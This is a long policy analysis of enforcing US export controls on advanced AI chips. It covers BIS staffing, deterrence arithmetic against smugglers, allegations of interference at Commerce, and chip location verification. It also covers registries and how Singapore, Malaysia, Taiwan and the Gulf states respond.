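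Licensing is also under strain. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, citing Bloomberg, reported that BIS had staff turnover of about 20%, that approvals were taking months, and that Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself. The November 2026 rule has since added licence requirements for five more countries. The law firm Sheppard Mullin complains in *More guards, no guides* that the 2027 request is almost entirely for enforcement. Kessler asked for 38 more engineers and technical experts on the licensing side, but mainly to support enforcement cases.

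Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of export control officers abroad at 12 in June 2025. The number has since roughly doubled, to 25, if both figures count the same posts. Kessler did not tell the committee how many of the 25 cover Southeast Asia or how many end-use checks they make.

If ten officers worked in Southeast Asia and each made two checks a week for 45 weeks, which is a generous guess, they would make 900 checks a year. SemiAnalysis counted at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, equal to more than 1,400 orders the size of the $7.6 million one in the Lui indictment. Even if they did nothing else, the officers couldn't visit the recipient of every such order once.

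A small team can check a single data centre fairly well, even a very large one, by switching on a random sample of its machines. For example, a cloud company might say it has 17,000 servers, about as many as would hold all of Megaspeed's imported chips. If a tenth of them are missing, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing server. Counting all 17,000 at one a minute would take an officer seven working weeks.

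More officers would mainly help BIS reach more sites, but they also need to know which sites to visit. Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or sold to a new owner, which they argue it could do under its existing powers. A smuggler could file a false notification, but an officer would then have a specific claim to check. Exporters must now file monthly reports for American-owned data centres in five countries, which is a step in this direction.

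### When a deal pays despite the risk

Suppose a smuggler sells servers worth V and gains a share m of that value if nobody catches him. If BIS does catch him, he loses the gain and pays the maximum civil penalty, twice the value of the deal. With p as the chance of being caught, the average result is

(1 − p) × mV − p × 2V

The deal has a positive expected profit whenever p is below m/(m + 2). That limit is about 5% for a 10% gain and 20% for a 50% gain. A smuggler who cares only about money and expects a 50% gain should therefore go ahead unless he thinks BIS will catch and fully punish at least one deal in five.

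The public cases allow only a rough estimate of the actual chance. Dennis counts four federal prosecutions since November 2025, with eleven defendants and about $974 million worth of chips and servers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were diverted through 2025, which would be worth about $14 billion at $31,000 each. Prosecutors have therefore brought charges over roughly 7% of the trade by value, or about 20% if all $2.5 billion of the servers in the Super Micro case went to China.

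At the 30% markup reported in China, and assuming every charge brings the maximum penalty, smuggling breaks even when the chance of being charged is 13%. If the chance is 7%, a deal earns the smuggler 14% of its value on average. If it is 20%, the smuggler loses 16% on average. These figures probably overstate the risk, because not every charge leads to a conviction and BIS often settles for much less than the maximum.

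The calculation also assumes that the smuggler can pay the penalty, which a shell company like Hao Global generally can't. If a company can pay only a fraction a of the deal's value, the 2 in the formula becomes a, and the limit becomes m/(m + a). A shell company with assets worth 5% of the deal and a 30% gain should go ahead unless its chance of being caught is above 86%. With no assets, it should always go ahead, even if Congress raised the maximum penalty to ten times the deal's value.

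Seizing the goods works better against such a company, because somebody has already paid for them. If agents detain the shipment, the smugglers lose its full value even when the company on the paperwork is worthless:

| Gain if undetected | Chance below which the deal pays, with a penalty of twice the value | Chance below which the deal pays, if smugglers lose only the goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
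| 30% | 13% | 23% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |

Seizure deters a company less than a fine it can pay, but it also works on companies that can't pay. Seizure has to happen before the goods reach China, which requires quick decisions about detaining shipments. BIS can impose a fine years later, as long as it acts within the legal time limit.

Prison is also effective against the people behind a shell company, because they can't shift a prison sentence onto the company. One defendant in California was sentenced to a year and a day, which is a serious penalty for someone earning a small commission but perhaps not for the organiser of a $100 million scheme, and matters even less to a buyer who never leaves China.

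BIS should therefore penalize established companies and front companies differently. Large fines make sense for server makers, distributors and banks, which can pay them and want to stay in business. These companies also control the supply of chips or money, so one that fears a fine may cut off several front companies. But if a company only made a domestic sale, BIS has to prove that it knew about the diversion. For front companies, detaining shipments and helping prosecutors charge the owners makes more sense. Recovering the money sent from China would hurt the buyers too.

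An agency that measures its success by total fines will be tempted to pursue companies that can pay large ones instead of smuggling rings. Applied Materials was easy to find, had records of its shipments and could pay $252 million. A case against a smuggling ring might take as many agents and bring in almost nothing, even if it stops more chips.

### The allegations against Commerce's leaders

On 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified, CBS News published *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Its four sources said that dozens of BIS investigations had stalled in 2025 because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others interfered. "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official said. Investigators became so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI.

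Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) gives more detail from the CBS account. One source said there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and other companies. The source said these were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Huang and general counsel Tim Teter. Another source said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. The Super Micro case had begun at BIS, and a former law enforcement official told CBS that agents don't normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up".

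A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

In August 2025, Teter emailed BIS agents who were investigating Megaspeed and said that Kessler had permitted him to contact them, according to *The New York Times*. Bloomberg reported that BIS staff had to send all requests concerning Nvidia through Kessler for some weeks that summer. The case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges were public as of 1 December.

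These facts, if true, have more than one explanation. A chipmaker's lawyer has good reason to talk to BIS about a customer, and agents need the chipmaker's sales records. An agency with too few staff has to drop some cases, and a transfer to the Justice Department can be routine. But an investigator who hears from a company's lawyer that the boss has approved the call may reasonably take it as a hint to be lenient.

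The timing partly supports the critics. BIS began examining Megaspeed in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not add it to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, according to *Top Trump Goon Thrown to the Wolves by His Own Team* (Neal, 2026). Delaying a blacklisting can protect an investigation by not alerting the target, but Megaspeed had known it was under suspicion since at least Nvidia's audit in late 2025.

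The public evidence for the wider allegation comes mostly from unnamed officials, and several news organisations may have spoken to the same ones. BIS's own case records could settle much of the question, because they should show when agents opened each of the 50 or 60 investigations, who closed it and the reason given. If a fifth of those investigations would have led to charges had they stayed open, there would have been ten to twelve more prosecutions, compared with the four that Dennis counts.

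Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions on 17 December. He withdrew from a public hearing planned for 10 December, then agreed to testify after the committee's chairman threatened to compel him. On 2 December the committee announced a sworn, transcribed interview, which CNBC said would be behind closed doors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*), but two days later Neal described it as a public hearing. As of 8 December the session was still scheduled, and the White House said Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*).

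### More money for enforcement

Congress decides whether BIS gets the $450 million. For fiscal 2026, BIS asked for $303 million, up from about $191 million, and Congress gave it $235 million, granting roughly 40% of the increase it wanted.

Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The enforcement unit would cost $179 million more a year, which the Applied Materials penalty alone would cover. But such cases don't come every year, and even with more agents, the government can't collect fines from a shell company.

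GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one year at a time. That makes it hard to say whether the increase to 669 enforcement positions matches what BIS needs. BIS had already grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, partly to enforce controls on Russia and to staff a new office for technology supply chains.

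The allegations against Commerce's leaders complicate the argument for more money. Hiring more agents would help if the current ones had too little time, but not if their superiors blocked their cases. Some lawmakers have suggested withholding the department's funds or taking export controls away from Lutnick, according to Mollman. Withholding money would punish the agents along with their superiors, so it might be better to fund the department on the condition that it report to Congress whenever a political appointee closes a case.

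### Rewards for whistleblowers

A bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would pay people who report export violations. Grunewald and Fist support the idea and suggest copying the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty. The SEC has awarded about $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion.

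Rewards could make it hard for smugglers to trust each other. Suppose five people share the 30% markup on $10 million worth of servers, so each gets $600,000. The maximum civil penalty would be $20 million, and a reward of 10–30% of that would be $2 million to $6 million. Any of the five would make more money by informing on the others, if the programme accepted informants who had taken part in the smuggling and BIS could collect the penalty.

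Usually the government couldn't collect a fine from a shell company, so a 30% share of it would be worth nothing to the person who reported the company. The rewards would best motivate employees of server makers and other companies with money, who may also be best placed to see the evidence. The programme could pay from a general fund instead, which would give people a reason to report shell companies too, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

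One reasonable objection is that employees might save evidence for the government instead of giving the compliance team an early warning that could stop the shipment. Another is that BIS would receive many weak tips, and Kessler says it already has more leads than it can handle.

Grunewald and Fist also propose letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Of these proposals, only this one directly addresses the claim that cases never got past Commerce, because a whistleblower could go to court without waiting for BIS. It could also expose honest companies to expensive lawsuits over classification mistakes, since civil liability for an unlicensed export doesn't require intent. Congress could limit such suits to knowing violations.

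### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control the use of American chips over a network. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule on remote access that November. The Act would give that rule a firmer legal basis, and could let BIS regulate American data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

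An opponent could reply that the November rule already covers most of the foreign data centres that matter, because their operators will want new chips. A general power over remote access could also reach ordinary cloud services unrelated to training large models, unless BIS defined it narrowly. Cloud companies would have to identify more of their customers, and some customers might move to providers that use Chinese chips.

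Limits on renting chips would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but a rental leaves only contracts, payments and computer logs, most of which the operator holds. BIS would need people who can read those logs, but its budget request is mostly for agents.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced other export-control bills in April 2026, including some on advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, which concerns location verification, raises mainly technical questions. Any of these bills that hasn't passed both chambers before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats then take control of the House and Senate, and supporters of the lapsed bills will have to reintroduce them.

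## Whether chips can report where they are

A company can show that an AI chip is not in China by measuring how quickly the chip responds to a message. This method is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it can't find a disconnected chip, so its usefulness depends largely on what happens to owners whose chips don't respond. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require such checks on exported chips. The Act is now less likely to lapse in January, because congressional negotiators included it in the annual defence bill they released on 8 December 2026.

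### Measuring distance by delay

A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the maker built into the hardware, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

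maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because cables don't run straight and routers take time to pass messages on. Signing also takes time, and if it takes 4 milliseconds, that alone adds 400 km. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes the timing as one-sided evidence, which can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far. A chip in Kuala Lumpur with a congested connection might take 40 milliseconds to reply, which is also consistent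 with it being in Shenzhen. Its owner can try again, since one fast reply in a hundred is enough to prove that the chip is near.

The signature prevents a computer in Singapore from answering on its own for a chip in Shenzhen. The computer has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which again takes at least 26 milliseconds. This protection fails if somebody copies the key out of the chip.

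The method also needs servers in the right places. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes putting trusted servers in or near the main data-centre hubs, with BIS periodically asking exporters or users to run the check. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using each server's past measurements to work out which distances usually go with which delays, which would give a likely position and not just a maximum distance.

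### How accurate it is

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes a trial that used 167 landmarks to place a V100, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100, within 270 km of its declared site. The method also rejected all eleven decoys. The researchers located a newer B200 to within 44 km. Accuracy depended largely on how many landmarks were nearby. Two chips are a small sample, but even an error of 270 km would be small enough to distinguish most of Southeast Asia from China.

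Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. At that accuracy, a check can't distinguish between two data centres in the same city, so it would miss a sale from a Malaysian company to a Chinese subsidiary across town.

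Location verification also can't show who is using a chip. A server in Johor reports the same location whether its tenant is a local bank or ByteDance. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access depends on where the tenant is headquartered, so operators still have to find that out by other means.

### Nvidia's software

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated tracking a chip's location by signal delay as highly feasible but imprecise, and estimated that it was two to four years away. Nvidia offered it sooner than that, announcing an optional version in December 2025 and making Fleet Intelligence, the software that includes it, generally available in May 2026.

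The customer installs a small program on each server. The program reports to an online portal, where Nvidia shows the customer an inventory of chips and warns of faults such as overheating. *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes the location check as comparing response times with expected values, and Wccftech reported that the result indicates which country the chip is in. The software is free and open source, as Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

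An honest operator may want the software for the fault warnings alone. But while it was optional, a smuggler could leave it off, so it could do little more than help honest companies prove their honesty. Nvidia has since started to make it a condition of doing business. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia announced a wider requirement on 30 November but, according to Voltgrid News, has not said when it takes effect, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

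*Nvidia developing new service* reports that the software relies on security features that Nvidia chips have had since the H100's generation. But Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that the signed proof of identity works only on Blackwell chips and their successors. This seems to be a limit of the product rather than the hardware, because *Near-Term Verification Methods* mentions a rudimentary working prototype on H100s. Most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were probably H100s and H200s, so software that can't properly identify them would miss a large part of the trade.

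It is also unclear how well the keys would withstand a determined attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* judged that the H100's protection against reloading old, flawed firmware was probably not secure enough, and that new chips might be needed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key. Two papers from 2026, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, instead try to recognise a chip by tiny differences left over from manufacturing. The latter ties each reply to a map of the delays inside the chip, and a substitute chip did not reproduce the map.

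Protection doesn't have to be perfect to deter smugglers. A smuggler who resells a $31,000 chip at a 30% markup earns about $9,300 on it, so an attack that costs more than that per chip isn't worth carrying out. A software flaw that could be exploited on every chip at no extra cost would be much worse, and the chipmaker would have to be able to fix it quickly.

### Chips that don't answer

A smuggled chip will usually have no connection to the landmark servers, since a cluster can train a model without one. BIS would therefore usually see a chip stop responding rather than report from Shenzhen, and chips that were never smuggled also stop responding when they break down or lose power.

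A chip in a box can't respond to a message either. In the Megaspeed case, Fleet Intelligence would have listed roughly 50,000 unresponsive chips without showing whether they were in warehouses, as Nvidia says, or in China. But the question would have come up sooner, and a rule could give the owner of an unresponsive chip, say, 30 days to switch it on or show it to an inspector. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have passed either test.

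The rule also needs a penalty. Grunewald and Fist suggest that BIS make chip owners abroad prove periodically that their chips aren't in China before they may import more. This would put pressure on a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it wouldn't deter a front company that places one big order and then disappears.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton's original bill of May 2025 was strict. It gave exporters 180 days to fit advanced chips with location verification and made them report any diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had turned location verification into one option among several:

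- regular audits or inventories at the chips' approved destination
- regular certification by an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips
- location checks using landmark servers
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary chooses

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 kept that approach, as *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to require it, but could demand only techniques that were feasible when the Act became law. The department could therefore satisfy the law by ordering inventories, even though the law is widely described as a chip-tracking mandate. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) also describes the measure heading into the defence bill as a choice between location tracking and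 inventory monitoring. Senator Warren, who supports the measure, seems to expect more, and said exported chips "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, makes two sensible criticisms. "Periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give operators time to prepare. A year is also a long time to wait in this market. If the deadline stays as it was in March and the bill becomes law this month, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

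Another gap is that the March text covers chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, but Hao Global bought its chips inside the United States and hid the exports. If chipmakers build location checks into every chip, the checks would cover chips like these in practice. If the department instead relies on audits at approved destinations, it would miss them because they never had an approved destination.

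The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December. The Act is one of three chip measures in that text, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the measures within days, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The Act was not yet law as of 8 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

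### The case against tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers seem to have disagreed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The article also reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. It is hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible now that Nvidia requires it of some customers.

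The association's more serious objection is that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law could make foreign buyers trust American chips less. Any program that answers outside messages gives hackers something to attack, and customers may suspect that a chip that can report its location can also be switched off remotely.

A location check doesn't require the ability to switch a chip off, and Nvidia says its software has no kill switch. Customers can read the published code, but they still have to trust the firmware underneath. The check can also keep a chip's exact location private. In one design from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the chip measures its own distance from a server and reports only that it is in a permitted area. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have required the Commerce Department to explain how its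 rule works in countries that restrict sending data abroad.

*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that GeoComply and others signed a letter supporting the Act. GeoComply, which sells location technology and would be an obvious supplier, called better verification a straightforward win for American security and industry.

In late July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Beijing objected again in July 2026, when Congress moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

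Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest reported quarter, according to Faisal, so it has sales there to lose. But tracking chips that Washington has allowed into China achieves little, because their country is already known and the method isn't precise enough to show whether one has moved to a nearby military laboratory. Exempting those chips from tracking would remove much of Beijing's complaint and barely weaken enforcement.

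Tracking could help sales in other markets. International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". Its sales chief said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

No one has found a good way to make chips that have already been sold report their location. Makers can offer new software for older models, but the owner of a diverted server has no reason to install it. The Act would not affect chips already in China, except by making them harder to replace.

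### Registries and random inspections

A registry of chip owners would be simpler. Each time a controlled chip changed hands, the seller would report its serial number, the new owner and the address. BIS would get much of this information from the notification rule that Grunewald and Fist proposed. An order of 100 servers involves 800 chips, and their records would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

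A smuggler could enter a false address, but prosecutors could charge him with making a false statement. The registry would also show when two companies claimed the same chip, or when a repair request came from someone other than the registered owner.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who is supposed to have each chip | False entries and unreported sales |
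| Location check | That a working chip is near a particular server | Chips that are offline, and who uses the rest |
| Random inspection | Whether the chips are there that day | Anything that happens after the visit |

Location checks and physical inspections work much better together. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 registered servers, of which 25 are in China and five are awaiting repair. An inspector who tests 29 servers at random has only about an even chance of picking a missing one. If location checks have already confirmed the other 970, the inspector can ask to see the 30 unconfirmed servers. Choosing two of those at random gives a 98% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

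Location checks are cheap once the software exists. If BIS needed 200 landmark servers at $20,000 a year each, the total would be $4 million, which is less than 2% of the agency's fiscal 2026 budget and enough to pay for 80 investigations and site visits at $50,000 each. Following up on chips that fail to report costs more. If 3% of a million registered chips were not reporting at any given time, BIS would have 30,000 to ask about, so it would need to start with the owners whose chips had gone unreported longest or in the largest numbers.

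A registry doesn't need new hardware, so it could cover H100s and other older chips that lawful owners still have. BIS could start with the serial numbers that server makers already keep and ask each first buyer where the machines are now.

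## What transit countries can do

BIS officers can't search a warehouse in Malaysia or Taiwan without local permission. The governments that can search one have mixed motives, because they want data centres and trade with both the United States and China. The United States says its export rules bind companies everywhere, but the rules don't oblige another country's police or customs officers to enforce them. A government that doesn't enforce them breaks no law, though its companies may no longer be able to buy chips.

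A transit country earns little from smuggling. The unexplained server trade from Malaysia to China in 2024–25 was about $3.2 billion. At a 30% markup, the smugglers would have made roughly $960 million, much of it for people outside Malaysia. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If tolerating smugglers deterred even 1% of that investment, Malaysia would lose more than it gained.

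Unlike smuggling, renting computing power to Chinese companies helps to fill a transit country's data centres. Its government therefore has good reason to help the United States against smugglers, but also to resist US pressure to turn away Chinese customers.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore controls exports of sensitive goods mainly using lists agreed by groups of countries, and its government has said that it isn't legally obliged to enforce another country's unilateral measures. Its prosecutors therefore used fraud law. In February 2025, after raids on 22 sites, they charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with deceiving suppliers about who would use the servers. A minister named the suppliers as Dell and Super Micro and said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia, possibly with Nvidia chips inside.

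Prosecutors value the transactions at about $390 million, enough to buy almost 1,400 servers at the price in the Lui indictment. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a criminal export violation in the United States.

Prosecutors can prove fraud only if somebody lied. If the supplier never asked who would use the servers, or if its own sales staff helped write the answer, prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone was deceived. The evidence can also be abroad. The court adjourned the case several times in 2025 while investigators waited for information from other countries, and it is unclear whether the court has since reached a verdict.

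Singapore's customs officers also cannot inspect most of the chips sold through the city, because the chips never arrive there. Companies with a billing address in Singapore accounted for nearly a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but a minister told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1%. For the rest, Singapore can investigate only invoices, bank records and company directors.

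### Malaysia's permit

Malaysia went further on 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a Malaysian permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which covers goods that are not on the country's control list when the exporter knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

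A permit requirement gives customs officers grounds to hold a shipment without proving that anyone deceived Dell. But a smuggler who declares AI servers as ordinary computer parts won't apply for a permit, so officers still have to open boxes. Relying on a catch-all clause can also lead to disputes over what an exporter suspected, and a freight forwarder that had an invoice and asked no questions could say it suspected nothing. Adding the chips to the control list would avoid those disputes, because exporters would need a permit whatever they suspected.

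The results so far look poor, although Malaysia doesn't seem to have published how many permits it has granted or refused. SemiAnalysis still found a large suspicious trade in servers through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026. In November 2026, sixteen months after the permit took effect, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). A working permit system would already have produced most of the records needed for that review.

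### Taiwan and the Keelung indictment

Taiwan assembles many of the servers, so it has the best chance to stop them before they reach a transit country. Yet sending advanced AI chips to China is not a crime under Taiwanese law. Taiwan lists China as a restricted destination for strategic goods, but the restrictions cover only 12 categories of chip-making equipment, not the chips, according to 許 (2026), in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, an article for Taiwan's public broadcaster.

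Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung had to work around this gap in August 2026, when they charged the nine people in the case involving Nvidia and Super Micro staff. Flying Tiger Technology allegedly got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers and ordered 130 Super Micro servers with B300 chips, which are newer than the B200. It said the servers would go into a data centre run by Chief Telecom. *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) is the fullest English account of the case.

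Nvidia and Super Micro require their staff to inspect the site for orders of this size. The defendants allegedly knew that Chief Telecom didn't have enough power or bandwidth for 130 servers. *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang nevertheless emailed senior colleagues that the check was complete. He also allegedly concealed that the money came from a Chinese company. If the allegations are true, the companies had the right check in place, but the person reporting its result was part of the scheme.

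The delivery came in three stages of 2, 64 and 64 servers. Prosecutors say that 74 reached China:

- 50 went through Indonesia
- 16 went straight to China
- eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong

The authorities seized the other 56 servers in Taiwan, or 43% of the order. At eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 chips. That shipment was small compared with the one alleged in New York, but the chips were among Nvidia's best.

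Reports differ on whether there are eight or nine defendants because there are two sets of charges. Eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the servers. The ninth and two of the eight face securities-law charges over money that allegedly left Albatron, a Super Micro distributor. The man who ran Flying Tiger is still at large. Prosecutors say he received more than $21.2 million from the resale, or about $287,000 per server. This sum is described as profit in the Chinese-language account and as proceeds in the English one. If it was profit, he made about as much on each server as Lui allegedly paid for one.

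Under Taiwan's breach-of-trust charge, Nvidia and Super Micro are the victims, much as Dell is a victim under the fraud charge in Singapore. The charge also limits the sentence to five years. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that prosecutors asked for that maximum for four of the defendants and for leniency for two who confessed. No court has ruled on the charges.

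Taiwan's economy minister said in October 2026 that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list. Shipping them to China could then bring criminal liability under the Foreign Trade Act. He gave no date, according to the newspaper 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). The plan also follows from commitments Taiwan made in its trade agreement with the United States. The minister had said in June that work was under way but needed agreement among several ministries, and on 7 December 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026) reported that the ministry was still drafting the plan.

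China is probably part of the reason for the delay. Chips and electronic components make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, although a limit based on computing power would not affect most of them. In April 2026 Beijing also adopted rules for retaliating against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries. A researcher at Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research warned that Taiwanese engineers posted to Shanghai could face legal action or be unable to leave if the two sides' rules conflict. A server maker has to consider that risk before giving American investigators its list of Chinese customers.

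### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

Alongside the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned governments that the Commerce Department would monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The department could restrict imports from such a country, add licence requirements for chips, or downgrade the country's status in the export control system. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

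Restricting imports would be a much heavier punishment than withholding chips, since it could hurt factories that have nothing to do with AI. The rule's summary doesn't explain what counts as tolerating evasion. Malaysia has a permit requirement but apparently few results from it, and Taiwan has an indictment but no law against the export, so either could be called tolerant or cooperative. A standard that vague is hard for a government to satisfy, though the US government may find the vagueness useful in negotiations.

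Within a day, Singapore's digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies with US officials. Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' export controls, the ministries said, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They promised to act against those who break Singapore's laws, but that promise does not cover those who break only US laws.

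Malaysia's first reaction was also cooperative. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), he said the government would notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had formally communicated the requirements, and that it was investigating alleged re-exports. The ministry also asked how the rule treats data centres that serve third parties, a sensible question because the rule leaves it unclear whether Chinese tenants share one limit.

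Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would still let companies from China or elsewhere invest and produce for their own markets. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

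The condition he described doesn't match the November rule, which in Malaysia mainly concerns chips coming in for use in data centres. He may have been describing a separate demand from trade negotiations. Malaysia's refusal can't get a Chinese tenant access to Nvidia chips, because BIS can refuse the operator's licence. But Malaysia can refuse to help with inspections, and it can let Chinese companies fill their Malaysian data centres with Chinese chips.

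Less is known about how Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have responded. Indonesia's response matters most for enforcement because two-thirds of the servers that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case went through the country.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and they responded by negotiating directly with the American government. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a partnership that included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the Emirates had promised to align their security rules more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centres at least as large as their own.

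In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

This arrangement suits enforcement fairly well because each country has one large buyer with close ties to the state. BIS knows whom to ask about a missing chip and can withhold the next batch if the answer is unsatisfactory.

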